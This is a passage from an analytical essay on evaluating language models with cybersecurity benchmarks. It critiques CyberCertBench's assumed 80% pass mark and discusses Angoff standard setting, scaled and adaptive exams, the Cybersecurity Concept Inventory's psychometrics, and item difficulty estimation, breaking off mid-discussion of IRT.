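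Some items have more than one right option. A Cisco question in the group's earlier work, for example, asks for the two best reasons to use private IP addresses, out of five options. CyberCertBench gives credit only if a model picks exactly the right options, so picking two at random on an item like this would succeed 10% of the time.

### Where the 80% came from

The figure comes from that earlier work, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates*, in which Keppler, Kunz and colleagues drew a line at 80% across a chart of models' scores and called it the "assumed passing accuracy." CyberCertBench uses the same figure as a human expert baseline and applies it to the Fortinet and ISA/IEC questions as well. Neither paper gives a source for the 80% figure.

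The pass mark probably didn't come from Cisco. According to Cisco's *Exam, Testing, and Certification Policies*, the company doesn't publish passing scores because they can change without notice and may vary by exam.

Fortinet discloses almost as little about its pass marks. In a reply to NunoRodr's *NSE5 exams passing score* on Fortinet's forum, an employee wrote that the company doesn't disclose the marks for levels 4 to 7 of the NSE program. But in a reply to burim's *I am taking nse4 5.4 tomorrow*, the same employee wrote that the pass mark for one older version of the level 4 exam was 60%.

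Pass marks in neighboring fields also tend to be lower than 80%. The ISTQB, which certifies software testers, requires 65%, according to Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* For a technical privacy exam, *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) uses two thresholds, a minimum cut of about 67% and a "definite pass" at 83.3%. The gap of 16 or 17 points suggests how uncertain a pass mark can be to anyone outside the certifying body.

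### How judges set a pass mark

ISA, the International Society of Automation, runs the exams on ISA/IEC 62443 and sets their pass marks with a modified Angoff method. According to ISA's *Exam Procedures*, several subject experts separately estimate the probability that a minimally competent person would answer each question correctly. ISA defines this person as someone who does the whole job adequately and safely without further training. The experts then discuss each question and reach a statistical consensus on its rating. The average of the ratings is the pass mark as a share of the questions, and their sum is the number of right answers needed to pass.

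Here is an invented example with three judges and five items:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Item 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Item 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Item 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Item 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 3.45 | 3.15 | 3.60 | 3.40 |

The pass mark is 3.4 correct answers out of 5, or 68%, so a candidate needs four to pass. The judges' individual pass marks would differ somewhat, at 69%, 63% and 72%.

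Suppose the certifier replaces item 1 with a question as hard as item 5. The sum falls to 2.9, or 58%, and three right answers are enough to pass. Passing requires the same competence as before, but the percentage is ten points lower because the questions are harder. Applying a pass mark to a different set of questions therefore requires knowing how hard those questions are.

The pass mark is also a minimum. A barely competent candidate would score close to it, and an expert should score higher. If the borderline candidate has an 80% chance of answering each item correctly, someone one unit more able on the Rasch scale would average 92%, and someone two units more able would average 97%. A model that scored 85% would pass this exam but score below both of these more able candidates.

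The researchers could have had judges rate the difficulty of the benchmark's questions. At a minute per question, rating all 437 would take each judge a little over seven hours, and the resulting pass mark would at least be based on these questions. It would still depend on the judges' opinions, though, and experts may misjudge what a barely qualified colleague finds hard.

### Scaled scores, trial items and adaptive exams

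Many certifiers report scaled scores, which can be mistaken for percentages. ISC2, which issues the CISSP certificate, scores its fixed-length exams from 0 to 1,000, with 700 as the passing score. ISC2's *Examination Scoring FAQs* explain that several versions of an exam are in use at once and may differ slightly in difficulty. ISC2 adjusts scores statistically so that 700 represents the same standard on every version, even if the number of right answers needed to reach it varies. Microsoft's *Exam scoring and score reports* describes a similar policy, under which easier sets of questions require more points to pass. CompTIA also uses scaled scores and doesn't disclose how many right answers a candidate needs to pass.

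A scaled passing score can be far from the percentage of right answers needed to pass, as an example from outside security shows. ARRT's *Exam Scoring* gives the passing score for exams in medical imaging as 75 on a scale from 1 to 99. A candidate might reach 75 with 131 right answers out of 200 (65.5%) on one version of an exam, and with 130 on a harder version. Reading the 75 as a percentage would put the pass mark at 150 right answers, 19 more than needed on the first version.

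ISC2 also tries out new questions on real candidates. According to ISC2's *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, each adaptive exam includes 25 unscored items that are being evaluated for future use. Candidates can't tell them from the scored ones, so they have good reason to take them seriously. Their answers give ISC2 evidence of how hard each item is for people who want to pass, and CyberCertBench has no such evidence. The answers could also reveal a faulty item before it affects anyone's result.

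An adaptive exam, now the only format for the CISSP, chooses each candidate's questions as the exam proceeds. The first question is well below the passing standard. After every answer, the computer updates its estimate of the candidate's ability and picks a question the candidate should have about a 50% chance of getting right. Once the candidate has answered 100 questions, the exam ends as soon as the 95% confidence interval for the estimate lies entirely above or below the passing standard. If that hasn't happened after 150 questions, the result depends on whether the final estimate meets the standard.

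As a result, nearly everyone gets about half the questions right. A strong candidate and a weak one may both score 50%, but the strong one will have faced harder questions. The CISSP therefore has no percentage pass mark, and a model's score on a fixed list of CISSP-style questions can't show whether it would pass.

### Questions from public sharing sites

The researchers collected CyberCertBench's questions from sites such as ExamTopics, where users post questions and answers for people preparing for exams. Cisco treats its exam questions as confidential and forbids candidates from copying or posting them, so the researchers couldn't simply check the questions against an official exam. Instead, they reviewed every question and its listed answer by hand and corrected or removed doubtful ones. They acknowledge that some errors probably remain.

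Even with a perfect answer key, these questions wouldn't form a typical exam. CyberCertBench notes that users tend to share questions they find difficult, surprising or relevant to the exam. If that makes the collection harder than a real exam, the equivalent pass mark would be lower. CyberCertBench also excludes drag-and-drop questions and questions with images, which could make the collection harder or easier. Fortinet's *NSE 4 FortiOS* lists drag-and-drop questions as part of the real exam. It also rules out partial credit, as does CyberCertBench's scoring.

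The exams differ in length and scope too. ISA offers several certificates for the 62443 standards. Its *Certificate Programs FAQs* list exams of 90 to 100 questions, each with a two-hour limit and no reference material. CyberCertBench has 53 questions on the standards and a single mark for all of them. Its Cisco set probably mixes levels as well, because the earlier study took 100 questions from an entry-level exam and 100 from an advanced one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the advanced questions there, which Keppler and colleagues couldn't explain. The questions people had posted for the advanced exam may simply have been easier for the model.

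Models may also have seen public questions, with their answers, during training. One way to check is to test them on altered questions. Ul Haq and Cabot prepared 515 altered versions of software-testing questions, using changes such as substituting synonyms and reordering the options. A lower score on the altered versions would suggest that a model had memorized the originals rather than learned the subject. CyberCertBench doesn't report such a test for its certification questions.

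### How the results depend on the mark

The number of models that "pass" depends heavily on where the line is. The scores for all 45 models make it possible to recount them at 65%, the ISTQB's mark, and at 60%, the old Fortinet one:

| Question set | Items | Best score | Models at 80% or above | At 65% or above | At 60% or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 200 | 91.5% | 14 | 35 | 37 |
| Fortinet ICS/SCADA | 43 | 88.4% | 23 | 40 | 44 |
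| ISA/IEC 62443 | 53 | 81.1% | 1 | 20 | 29 |
| Fortinet NSE | 141 | 62.4% | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the Cisco questions. The researchers conclude that leading models have reached "human expert level" in general networking and IT security. The evidence for this from the certification questions is that 14 models reached an assumed pass mark. If the mark had been 75%, 24 models would have passed, and at 85% only six would have.

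On ISA/IEC 62443, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model above 80%, with 43 of 53 questions right. With one more mistake it would have scored 79.2%, and no model would have passed. The score's 95% interval runs from about 69% to 89%, and as the highest of 45, it probably reflects some luck. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 39 right. The four-question gap isn't significant even if the older model correctly answered everything the newer one did plus four more, the case most favorable to significance (p = 0.125).

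The researchers say performance on this set collapsed and infer that models lack the deep, formal knowledge they would need to be reliable in industrial settings. The models did score lower than on the Cisco questions. But if ISA's experts had rated these 53 questions and arrived at a pass mark of 65%, twenty models would have passed, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Caution about using models in a power plant seems sensible whether or not they reach an assumed pass mark.

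The Fortinet NSE results look like the clearest failure against the 80% mark, but it's hard to say that the top models would fail an actual NSE exam. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 tied for first place with 88 of 141 questions right, or 62.4%. The 95% interval, roughly 54% to 70%, is well short of 80% but includes 60%, the only pass mark that Fortinet is known to have used for an NSE exam. That mark was for an older version of the level 4 exam, and this set covers a wider range of Fortinet's products, so the results don't show that the two models would pass today either.

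These questions remain hard for newer models. GPT-5 got only two more of them right than GPT-3.5 did, although it beat GPT-3.5 by 18.5 percentage points on the Cisco set. Fortinet's configuration details may be rare in training data, as the researchers suggest, or they may have changed between product versions, leaving some answers in the key out of date. Scores from a few certified Fortinet administrators would help distinguish these explanations. If they averaged 90%, the problem would be the models, but if they also averaged 60%, it would more likely be the questions.

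### The case for using a pass mark

A pass mark still has advantages over a small panel of volunteers. If the certifier publishes it, anyone can look it up for free and check it. Judges who rate questions for an active exam program have a reason to be careful, and their ratings don't depend on whether a volunteer got tired or asked a chatbot for help. Most importantly, the mark is tied to a real decision, because someone who reaches it gets a certificate that employers may take into account. Whether a model would pass the exam is also easier to understand than whether it beats the mean of 14 students and professionals.

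Ul Haq and Cabot's study of software-testing exams comes closer to answering such a question. The ISTQB publishes sample exams with their answers and the 65% pass mark, so the researchers didn't have to guess the mark or rely on users' answer keys. They gave 60 models 30 of these exams, with 1,171 questions in total. Only Gemini 3 Flash and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed all 30.

The study included models newer than CyberCertBench's, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but each failed at least one exam. This doesn't necessarily make them worse, because a model with a 97% chance of passing each exam would pass all 30 only 40% of the time, assuming the results were independent.

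Even here, the pass mark doesn't fit perfectly, because some of the expert-level exams include essays, which the researchers left out. A model that scored 65% on the multiple-choice part therefore hasn't passed the whole exam. No one took the sample exams alongside the models, so the study can't show how certified testers compare with them.

No results on CyberCertBench's four sets appear to be public for models released in 2026. The newest models in the paper date from late 2025, and other teams can't simply download the test and rerun it, because the full questions are available only to qualified researchers on request. Current models probably score higher than the ones in the table, at least on the ISA/IEC questions, where scores had plenty of room to improve.

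### Filtering out what small models know

Because leading models already did well on some of the questions, the researchers also made a harder "PRO" version. They gave every question to three small models, Ministral 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and dropped it if at least two of them answered correctly. This removed about half of the certification questions, but the share varied by set:

| Question set | Original items | Dropped | Left in PRO | Share dropped |
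|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 200 | 109 | 91 | 54.5% |
| Fortinet ICS/SCADA | 43 | 29 | 14 | 67.4% |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | 53 | 24 | 29 | 45.3% |
| Fortinet NSE | 141 | 55 | 86 | 39.0% |

The filter measures what these three models tend to get right, and luck plays a part in that. On a four-option question that none of them knows, the chance that at least two guess correctly is

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156

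or about 16%, if they guess independently. Conversely, if each model has a 60% chance of getting a question right, it survives the filter 35% of the time. Some very obscure questions therefore disappear as "easy," while some fairly easy ones stay. With only 14 items left, the ICS/SCADA set is also too small to be of much use, since each answer is worth seven percentage points.

The three filter models score low on PRO by design. PRO keeps only questions that at most one of them got right, so their combined average on the same answers can't exceed 33%. That explains much of the fall in Ministral 3B's average, from 62% to 18%. The results for models outside the filter are more informative. Qwen2.5 7B, also a small model, lost 25 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 lost much less. PRO therefore separates strong models from weaker ones better than the original does.

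The remaining questions aren't necessarily harder for people. Many of the hardest items ask about the exact behavior of a vendor's commands or the order in which a firewall applies its rules, and an administrator who works with that firewall every day may find them easy. The filter also makes the 80% line even less meaningful. In the five-item Angoff example, dropping the two easiest items for people would lower the pass mark from 68% to 57%. Dropping items that are easy for small models would change the mark by an amount nobody can work out without new ratings.

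A more serious side effect is that the filter tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. A small model that picks the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, so the question seems hard and stays in. The filter removes it only if at least two of the three models pick the same wrong option as the key. Suppose 22 of the 437 original questions, or 5%, have wrong keys, and the filter removes two of them. The other 20 would make up 9% of the 220 questions left in PRO, and a specialist who knew every answer could score no higher than 91%.

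Since PRO keeps about half of the questions, filtering can at most double the overall share of wrong keys, though it could triple the share in the ICS/SCADA set. The increase could also be smaller than in this example, because popular misconceptions may lead small models to the same wrong answers as the users who post answers. The filter would remove a question if two of the models gave the answer in the mistaken key.

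Wrong keys may matter here. When the researchers sorted each set by difficulty for models, as they did with CyberMetric-80, even the largest open models scored below 40% on the hardest third of the ISA/IEC and NSE questions, and accuracy on the ISA/IEC ones barely rose with model size. They take this as a sign that bigger models don't acquire the specialized knowledge. But accuracy would also stay flat if many of those questions had wrong keys, because knowing more wouldn't raise a model's score on them. The researchers could test this by rechecking the PRO questions on which the best models agree with each other but not with the key.

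## The Cybersecurity Concept Inventory: a security test screened on people

CyberCertBench used three small language models to decide which questions were hard enough to keep. The Cybersecurity Assessment Tools (CATS) project used students instead. It began in 2014, involves researchers at three American universities, and has produced two tests, each with 25 five-option questions.

The Cybersecurity Concept Inventory (CCI) is for students who have just finished a first course in security, and the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment (CCA) is for those who have completed a whole degree or track. A concept inventory tests whether people understand a subject's main ideas, not how many facts they remember. Sherman, Herman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* that the purpose is to compare ways of teaching.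 Employers told the researchers they wanted a test to help with hiring, but the researchers did not design or validate theirs for that.

*The CATS Hackathon* (Sherman, Oliva et al., 2019) gives an example from the CCA. The test taker sees a log of seven actions by three employees and has to pick the most serious malicious activity it suggests. One evening Bob sends 122,164 kilobytes to a file-sharing site and the same amount to a USB drive. The next morning Alice sends exactly that amount to an outside computer, and Charlie downloads slightly more from the file-sharing site. The nearly identical sizes suggest that the three worked together to steal data. Test takers can't answer this question from memory alone, whereas many questions in CyberMetric and CyberCertBench require little more than recall.

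### Agreeing on what to test

The team chose the topics with a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals separately, see the group's ratings and anonymous comments, and rate again until they largely agree. This keeps forceful people from dominating the group. Thirty-six experts took part in the fall of 2014, 33 of them in the process for the CCI, though only about 20 stayed active throughout.

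*Creating a Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* (Sherman, Oliva and colleagues, 2017) reports that the experts rated each topic from 1 to 10 for importance, difficulty and timelessness. Anyone whose rating fell outside the middle half of the group's had to explain why in writing. The five topics rated most important, each with a median of 9, were identifying vulnerabilities, identifying attacks, devising a defense, identifying security goals, and identifying likely targets and attackers.

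All five involve thinking about an adversary, partly because of the instructions. The first round produced nearly the same topics for both tests, so the organizers restarted the CCI process and asked specifically for topics about adversarial thinking. The experts had emphasized adversarial thinking before the restart, but the final list isn't an independent measure of what they consider most important in security.

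### From interviews to wrong options

In spring 2016 the team held 26 think-aloud interviews, in which students who had taken at least one security course talked through invented scenarios for an hour. The team was looking for misconceptions it could use as wrong options (distractors).

In one scenario, a customer named Mike O'Brien registers on a shopping site, and a database error appears in the logs. The likely cause is the apostrophe in his name, which the database has read as the end of a piece of text. An attacker could use the same weakness to run their own commands on the database. One student thought checking input on the customer's computer would be enough, because security on the server costs too much. But attackers control their own computers and can bypass any check there.

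The team turned this mistake into a distractor, "Place security controls at the client side." The right answer is to clean up the input on the server. In a later pilot, 52% of students answered correctly. The rate was 28% in the lowest-scoring third and 85% in the highest-scoring third.

Interviews took a lot of work to transcribe and analyze, and they didn't cover every scenario the team later wrote. Sherman and colleagues now recommend simply giving students each question without options and collecting their wrong answers. Even with good material, the fourth distractor was usually the hardest to find.

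Writing whole questions was slow too. Seventeen educators and professionals spent two days at the 2018 hackathon and produced four promising new CCA questions, along with comments on 48 existing drafts. When experts disagreed with an answer, they had usually assumed something that the scenario didn't state, so the team added details until one option was clearly best.

### Expert review and a pilot with 142 students

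*Initial Validation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory*, by Offenberger, Herman and colleagues, describes the next two steps. Twelve experts, eleven of them instructors, answered 32 draft questions, saw the intended answers, and rated each question from "accept" to "reject." The team kept 24 of the questions and added one that the experts had not reviewed. It dropped questions the experts disagreed on, unless it could resolve the disagreement with them.

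In the pilot, 142 students at six universities answered the 25 questions. They averaged 8.6 correct answers, or 34%, compared with the five expected from guessing. Correcting for guessing lowers the average to 18%. Five questions fell below the team's lower limit for a useful item, which was 20% correct answers.

The test's reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.78. Alpha usually falls between 0 and 1 and is higher when people who do well on some questions also tend to do well on the others. Offenberger and colleagues treat 0.7 as the minimum and 0.8 as good.

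The five groups of questions, one for each core concept, had much lower reliabilities, between 0.22 and 0.50, because they were short. Cutting a test to a fifth of its length would be expected to lower its reliability from 0.78 to about 0.41, and the five groups averaged 0.40. They were no more consistent than random sets of five questions, so the team advises against reporting a score for each concept. Benchmarks that report scores by category could run the same check.

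The pilot was also a test of the builders' judgment. Offenberger (2019), in *Validating a Concept Inventory for Cybersecurity*, lists the difficulty that the team had expected of each question:

| Expected difficulty | Questions | Average share correct | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 | 38% | 24% to 52% |
| Medium | 16 | 35% | 10% to 66% |
| Hard | 3 | 19% | 14% to 28% |

The three questions labeled "hard" were harder on average, but those labeled "easy" and "medium" differed little in difficulty. The easiest and hardest questions in the test were both labeled "medium," even though the people who chose the labels had interviewed students and spent years on the questions.

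### The question that misled the best students

The hardest question, which 10% of test-takers answered correctly, concerned a nuclear treaty between two countries that distrust each other. A monitoring device sends messages that neither country should be able to alter. The device uses a secret key to calculate a code for each message, but both countries also have the key. Either country could therefore change a message and calculate a valid new code, so the design can't work.

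The correct option said only that the design could not meet the requirements. Among the top third of students, 18% chose it and 59% chose a version that included the current time in the code. Students of lower ability were less likely to choose that distractor, which drew 36% of the middle third and 22% of the bottom third.

A pattern like this can mean the answer key is wrong. Here the team concluded that the key was right but the option was too vague, since it worked like "none of the above" and gave students nothing to check. They revised the option to state that the design fails because the two countries can modify the message.

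### The revised test and its statistics

*Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* (Poulsen, Herman and colleagues, 2021) reports on the revised version, using data from 354 students at 29 colleges. Most were computer science majors in the second half of their degree. The researchers excluded another 220 students who didn't finish the test or took less than 15 minutes, about the time needed just to read the questions.

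Adding up the share of correct answers on each question gives an average score of 11 out of 25, or 44%, ten percentage points higher than in the pilot. The share ranged from 19% to 68% across questions. The rewording probably raised scores, but excluding students who rushed may have too, since the pilot didn't exclude them.

The paper's before-and-after table hides some of the improvement because it appears to match old and new questions by number. Twelve questions had moved down by one number after the team moved one of the harder questions to the CCA and inserted a new one in eighth place. When the questions are matched by topic, 21 of the 24 that carried over became easier, and the share of correct answers to the treaty question rose from 10% to 33%.

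Poulsen and colleagues also conclude that the revisions made the questions better at separating strong students from weak ones. Average discrimination rose from 0.29 to 0.40, but the two figures seem to come from different formulas. If discrimination is the correlation between the score on an item and a total that includes that item, multiplying each item's discrimination by its standard deviation and adding the results gives the standard deviation of the total score. For the revised test, the sum is 4.7, close to the 4.8 implied by the test's reliability. For the pilot, the sum is 3.3, but the standard deviation of the total score was 4.6.

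So the pilot's figures must leave the item out, while the later ones include it and are inflated. Leaving it out of the later figures too would lower their average to about 0.31 and put three questions below the usual minimum of 0.2, as many as in the pilot. Reliability was 0.78 both times. The revisions made the test easier, but there is little sign that they made it better at distinguishing stronger students from weaker ones.

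The researchers also fitted three IRT models. The two-parameter model fitted significantly better than the Rasch model, so the questions did not all separate students equally well. The three-parameter model, which allows for guessing, did not reach a stable solution. On a scale where student ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, question difficulty ranged from −2.00 to 2.04 and discrimination from 0.37 to 1.47.

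Two questions that are almost equally easy differ widely in discrimination. The last two columns give the model's predictions for students one standard deviation below and above the mean:

| Question | Share correct | Discrimination | Weaker student | Stronger student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (network design) | 67% | 0.37 | 59% | 75% |
| 23 (law firm's records) | 68% | 1.47 | 40% | 93% |

Question 23 is about how a law firm can best keep an opposing firm from reading its client database. The right answer is to disconnect the local network from the internet, but many students preferred an advanced firewall. The same preference for digital solutions over physical ones had also appeared in earlier interviews.

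Twenty-five questions, even good ones, are too few to measure one person precisely. A student's score has a standard error of about 2.2 questions, so its 95% margin is more than four questions either way. The team built the test to compare whole classes, where this imprecision matters less.

### What the wrong options detect

Question 3 is about a forged digital signature. Bob receives an order for shares, signed with Alice's private key. The shares collapse, and Alice denies having signed the order, pointing out that Charlie has been caught forging her signature. The test taker has to choose the most likely way that Charlie did it. Here are the options in slightly different words, with the mistaken belief behind each wrong one:

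| Option | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| A. He copied the signature from an older order | A digital signature can move between documents, like a handwritten one |
| B. He worked out her private key from her signature | A signature gives away the key that made it |
| C. He altered her signature to fit another document | Small changes can produce a new valid signature |
| D. Alice gave him her private key | Correct |
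| E. He wrote a new document with the same signature | A forger can find two documents that share a signature |

A secure signature system rules out every answer except D. People don't normally hand over their private keys, but Alice lost money on the shares and has a reason to lie. The question therefore requires knowledge of signatures and some suspicion of the victim.

More students chose option A (122) than the right answer (119). Poulsen and colleagues suspect that those who chose A were thinking of ink signatures, though they didn't interview the students. Five other questions had a distractor that was more popular than the right answer. These questions still worked, because stronger students were more likely to answer them correctly.

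### Cost and recruitment

By 2020 the project's total funding came to $21,756 for each of the 50 questions in its two tests. That overstates the cost of the questions, since the money also paid for eight research papers and other work. At the same rate, a 1,000-question benchmark would cost almost $22 million. The team was still collecting data six years after the project began.

Finding people was a constant problem. The project's federal grant, as Grantome reproduces it, set minimum numbers for each test:

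| | Planned | Achieved for the CCI |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with students taking the draft test | 30 | About 7 |
| Expert reviewers | 20 | 12 |
| Students in the pilot | 200 | 142 |
| Students in the main study | 1,000 | 354 |

About 1% of emails to strangers got a response. Teachers at conferences often promised to help and then didn't. Most of the successful recruitment came through instructors the researchers knew personally, and almost no students took the test unless their instructor offered something in return, usually extra credit. This produced a convenience sample, with two universities supplying 44% of the students.

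Paid crowd workers were easy to find but unsuitable. The team offered 25 cents per response on Mechanical Turk and requested people with computer science degrees. To check, it asked for the sum of 11 and 62 in binary. Of the 425 responses it counted as valid, ten had the right answer.

It was harder to recruit test-takers for the CCA because fewer students finish a whole security curriculum. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment* (Herman, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports results from 193 students at seven colleges and universities. It describes the CCA as a difficult test that gives more information about high-performing students.

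### What a model benchmark could borrow

Builders of model benchmarks usually don't pilot their questions on people, and the CCI shows what they could gain by doing so. With 354 answers per question, the share of students who get a question right has a 95% margin of about five percentage points either way, compared with roughly 46 for the RSAC quiz, which had four answers per question. The answers also show which wrong options attract weaker students and which questions mislead the strongest ones. Even the smaller pilot was enough to reveal the problem with the treaty question.

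The main obstacle is the number of students needed. At the pilot's rate of 142 students for every 25 questions, testing 1,000 questions would take 5,680 students, and the CATS team struggled to find a few hundred. A benchmark with 100 carefully chosen questions would need 568, which is still a lot but perhaps possible for a large company or a group of universities.

The CCI's numbers also come from students, not practitioners. A model that scored 60% would beat the average student by 16 points, but this would not show how it compares with security analysts. The 12 expert reviewers answered the draft questions before seeing the key, and the 17 hackathon participants took both tests. Offenberger and colleagues report the reviewers' ratings but not their scores. Publishing those scores would give the CCI at least a small expert baseline, although most of these experts were teachers and some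 questions have changed since.

The CCI also could not rank strong models. Its questions measure students slightly above average most precisely. According to the fitted statistical model, someone three standard deviations above the average student would score about 22 out of 25, with a 95% margin on their ability of about 1.6 standard deviations either way. The test therefore could not separate a model with 22 right answers from one with 24.

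Offenberger's thesis prints the entire pilot version, and the project's papers discuss several questions along with their answers. Researchers need this material to judge the test, but any recent model may have been trained on it.

### Language models on the two tests

Researchers connected with the project have given both tests to language models. In a 2023 talk, *What generative AI systems know about cybersecurity*, Finin compared the CCA results of ChatGPT and Google's Bard with those of the 193 students. Huang (2025), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Cybersecurity Misconceptions?*, compared five models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to OpenAI's o1, with earlier students on both tests and examined o1's output in detail.

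Comparisons like these can go beyond total scores because the distractors correspond to known student misconceptions. If a model chose option A in the signature question, its error might reflect the students' misconception that a signature can be copied from one document to another, or it might have a cause unrelated to signatures.

An example from physics shows how different the reasons can be. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compares three models with 267 first-year students on a test about relative motion. On one question, 87% of students chose the right answer, while GPT-5.2 chose a wrong one in 97% of its attempts. The researchers traced this to the word "comoving" and reran the question with "attached" instead. A pilot with students would have shown that the original question was easy for them, but not that a model would fail it.

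## Difficulty labels and difficulty estimated from model answers

Most builders of model benchmarks lack data like the CCI's on how hard people find their questions. Some group questions by the kind of thinking they seem to require, and others estimate difficulty from language models' answers. Both methods cost much less than recruiting people, but neither directly measures how hard people find the questions.

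### Recall and reasoning in SecBench

*SecBench* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2024) collected 44,823 multiple-choice and 3,087 short-answer questions. Most are in Chinese and came from a public question-writing contest. GPT-4 labeled each question "knowledge retention" or "logical reasoning," and the researchers expected the reasoning questions to be harder.

GPT-4 had to label questions by fairly mechanical rules. A question counted as reasoning if it contained a calculation, code or a Linux command, or if it was built around a detailed description of an invented person or company. One question labeled as reasoning describes an organization that shuts down a file-transfer service because it has serious vulnerabilities, and asks what type of risk treatment this is. Anyone who has memorized the four standard types of risk treatment can give the answer, risk avoidance, with very little reasoning.

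The labels match the scores in one format but not in the other. These are the averages for the 13 models:

| Format | Recall | Reasoning | Models that scored lower on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 87.8% | 80.8% | 13 of 13 |
| Short answer | 68.8% | 72.3% | 2 of 13 |

The seven-point gap on multiple choice may partly reflect where the questions came from. English questions were harder than Chinese ones for every model, by 13 points on average, and the paper doesn't report how many questions in each language are labelled reasoning or recall. Language alone could explain the whole gap only if about two-thirds of the reasoning questions were in English, compared with 15% of the recall questions. That seems unlikely, but a smaller imbalance could explain part of the gap.

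GPT-4o-mini graded each short answer out of ten. An answer to a scenario question can earn partial credit with sensible general advice, which is harder to do when a question asks for a specific fact. This could be why the order reversed. Whatever the reason, the "reasoning" label doesn't reliably identify questions that are harder for models, and Jing and colleagues report no human scores that could show whether it does so for people.

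### Facts, concepts and procedures in CSEBenchmark

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, had people assign the labels. They took 345 topics from three online study guides for security careers, and two practitioners sorted these into facts to memorize, concepts to understand and procedures to practice. A more experienced colleague settled disagreements. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote questions to suit each type. The resulting test, CSEBenchmark, has 11,050 questions:

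| Type | Questions | Average score of 12 models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 660 | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| Conceptual | 2,386 | 90.3% | 94.8% |
| Procedural | 8,004 | 69.9% | 81.8% |

Eight of the twelve models did slightly better on conceptual questions than on factual ones, so the scores don't show that understanding a concept is harder than memorizing a fact. Every model did much worse on procedural questions.

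The strict scoring may exaggerate that last gap. A model got credit for a question only if it chose the correct answer in all 20 attempts. The correct answer appeared in each of the four positions five times. A model with an independent 99% chance of success on each attempt would get credit only 82% of the time. Some procedural questions counted as failures may therefore be ones the model usually answers correctly.

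Familiarity seems to matter as much as the type of knowledge. At least one model scored 90% or more on 46 of the 88 procedural topics, including common commands such as ping. No model reached 80% on another 24, which were mostly about specialized tools such as Autopsy, a program for examining seized disks. People who use these tools every day may find those topics easy, as with CyberCertBench's firewall questions.

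The researchers already have data that could show whether procedural questions are harder for people too. To check the answer key, people with security expertise answered all 11,468 draft questions without seeing the source material, and a senior expert reviewed disagreements. This took 672 hours, or about three and a half minutes per question, and uncovered 384 wrong keys. The comparison would use the share of sound questions of each type that these experts missed.

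### From a response matrix to item difficulty

Estimating difficulty from answers starts with a response matrix. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* provides one for a benchmark on threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. About 2,500 of its 5,483 items are multiple choice. The rest ask a model to match a vulnerability to its entry in CWE, the catalog of weaknesses, to rate a vulnerability's severity, or to identify the group behind an attack. Five models answered every item:

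| Model | Share correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.6% |

The next step is to fit an IRT model, which means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most likely. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes a procedure that updates the abilities while holding the item parameters fixed, then updates the item parameters while holding the abilities fixed, and repeats until the estimates converge. Only the gaps between ability and difficulty affect the predictions, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, such as the average ability.

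Under the Rasch model, the best estimate of an item's difficulty b is the value that makes the expected number of correct answers equal the actual number:

number of models that got the item right = sum over models of 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − b)))

The left side is a count, so two items that the same number of models got right receive the same difficulty, whichever models those were. When every model has answered every item, the Rasch model therefore ranks the items in the same order as the share correct does. It also places models and items on a common scale, and it can still compare items when different models answered different ones. The two-parameter model also takes into account which models were right, and uses this to estimate discrimination.

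The analyst then checks the fit. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, ran four checks on each response matrix before fitting and three afterward to see whether the estimates had settled. For most benchmarks, they also left out one model at a time to see whether the difficulties changed. To check a single item, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* sorts models into six groups by their score on the rest of the test and plots each group's share correct on the item. The line should rise from the weakest group to the strongest.

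A further check is whether a single ability is enough to explain the answers. It wasn't in one example from the same paper, a test of simple deduction about which animals fear which. The items clustered by the animal in the right answer, so the results partly reflected models' bias toward certain animals. CTIBench could have a similar problem, since a model might be good at rating severity but bad at naming attackers. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) accounts for such patterns by also giving each model and item a position on a map. When a model and an item are close together, the model is more likely to answer correctly than its overall ability would suggest.

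### What five models can show about 5,483 items

With five models, an item can have only six solve rates: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. If the models are treated as equally able, which is roughly true of these five, the Rasch difficulties are:

| Models that got the item right | Difficulty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite estimate | |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 3 | −0.41 | 0.91 |
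| 4 | −1.39 | 1.12 |
| 5 | No finite estimate | |

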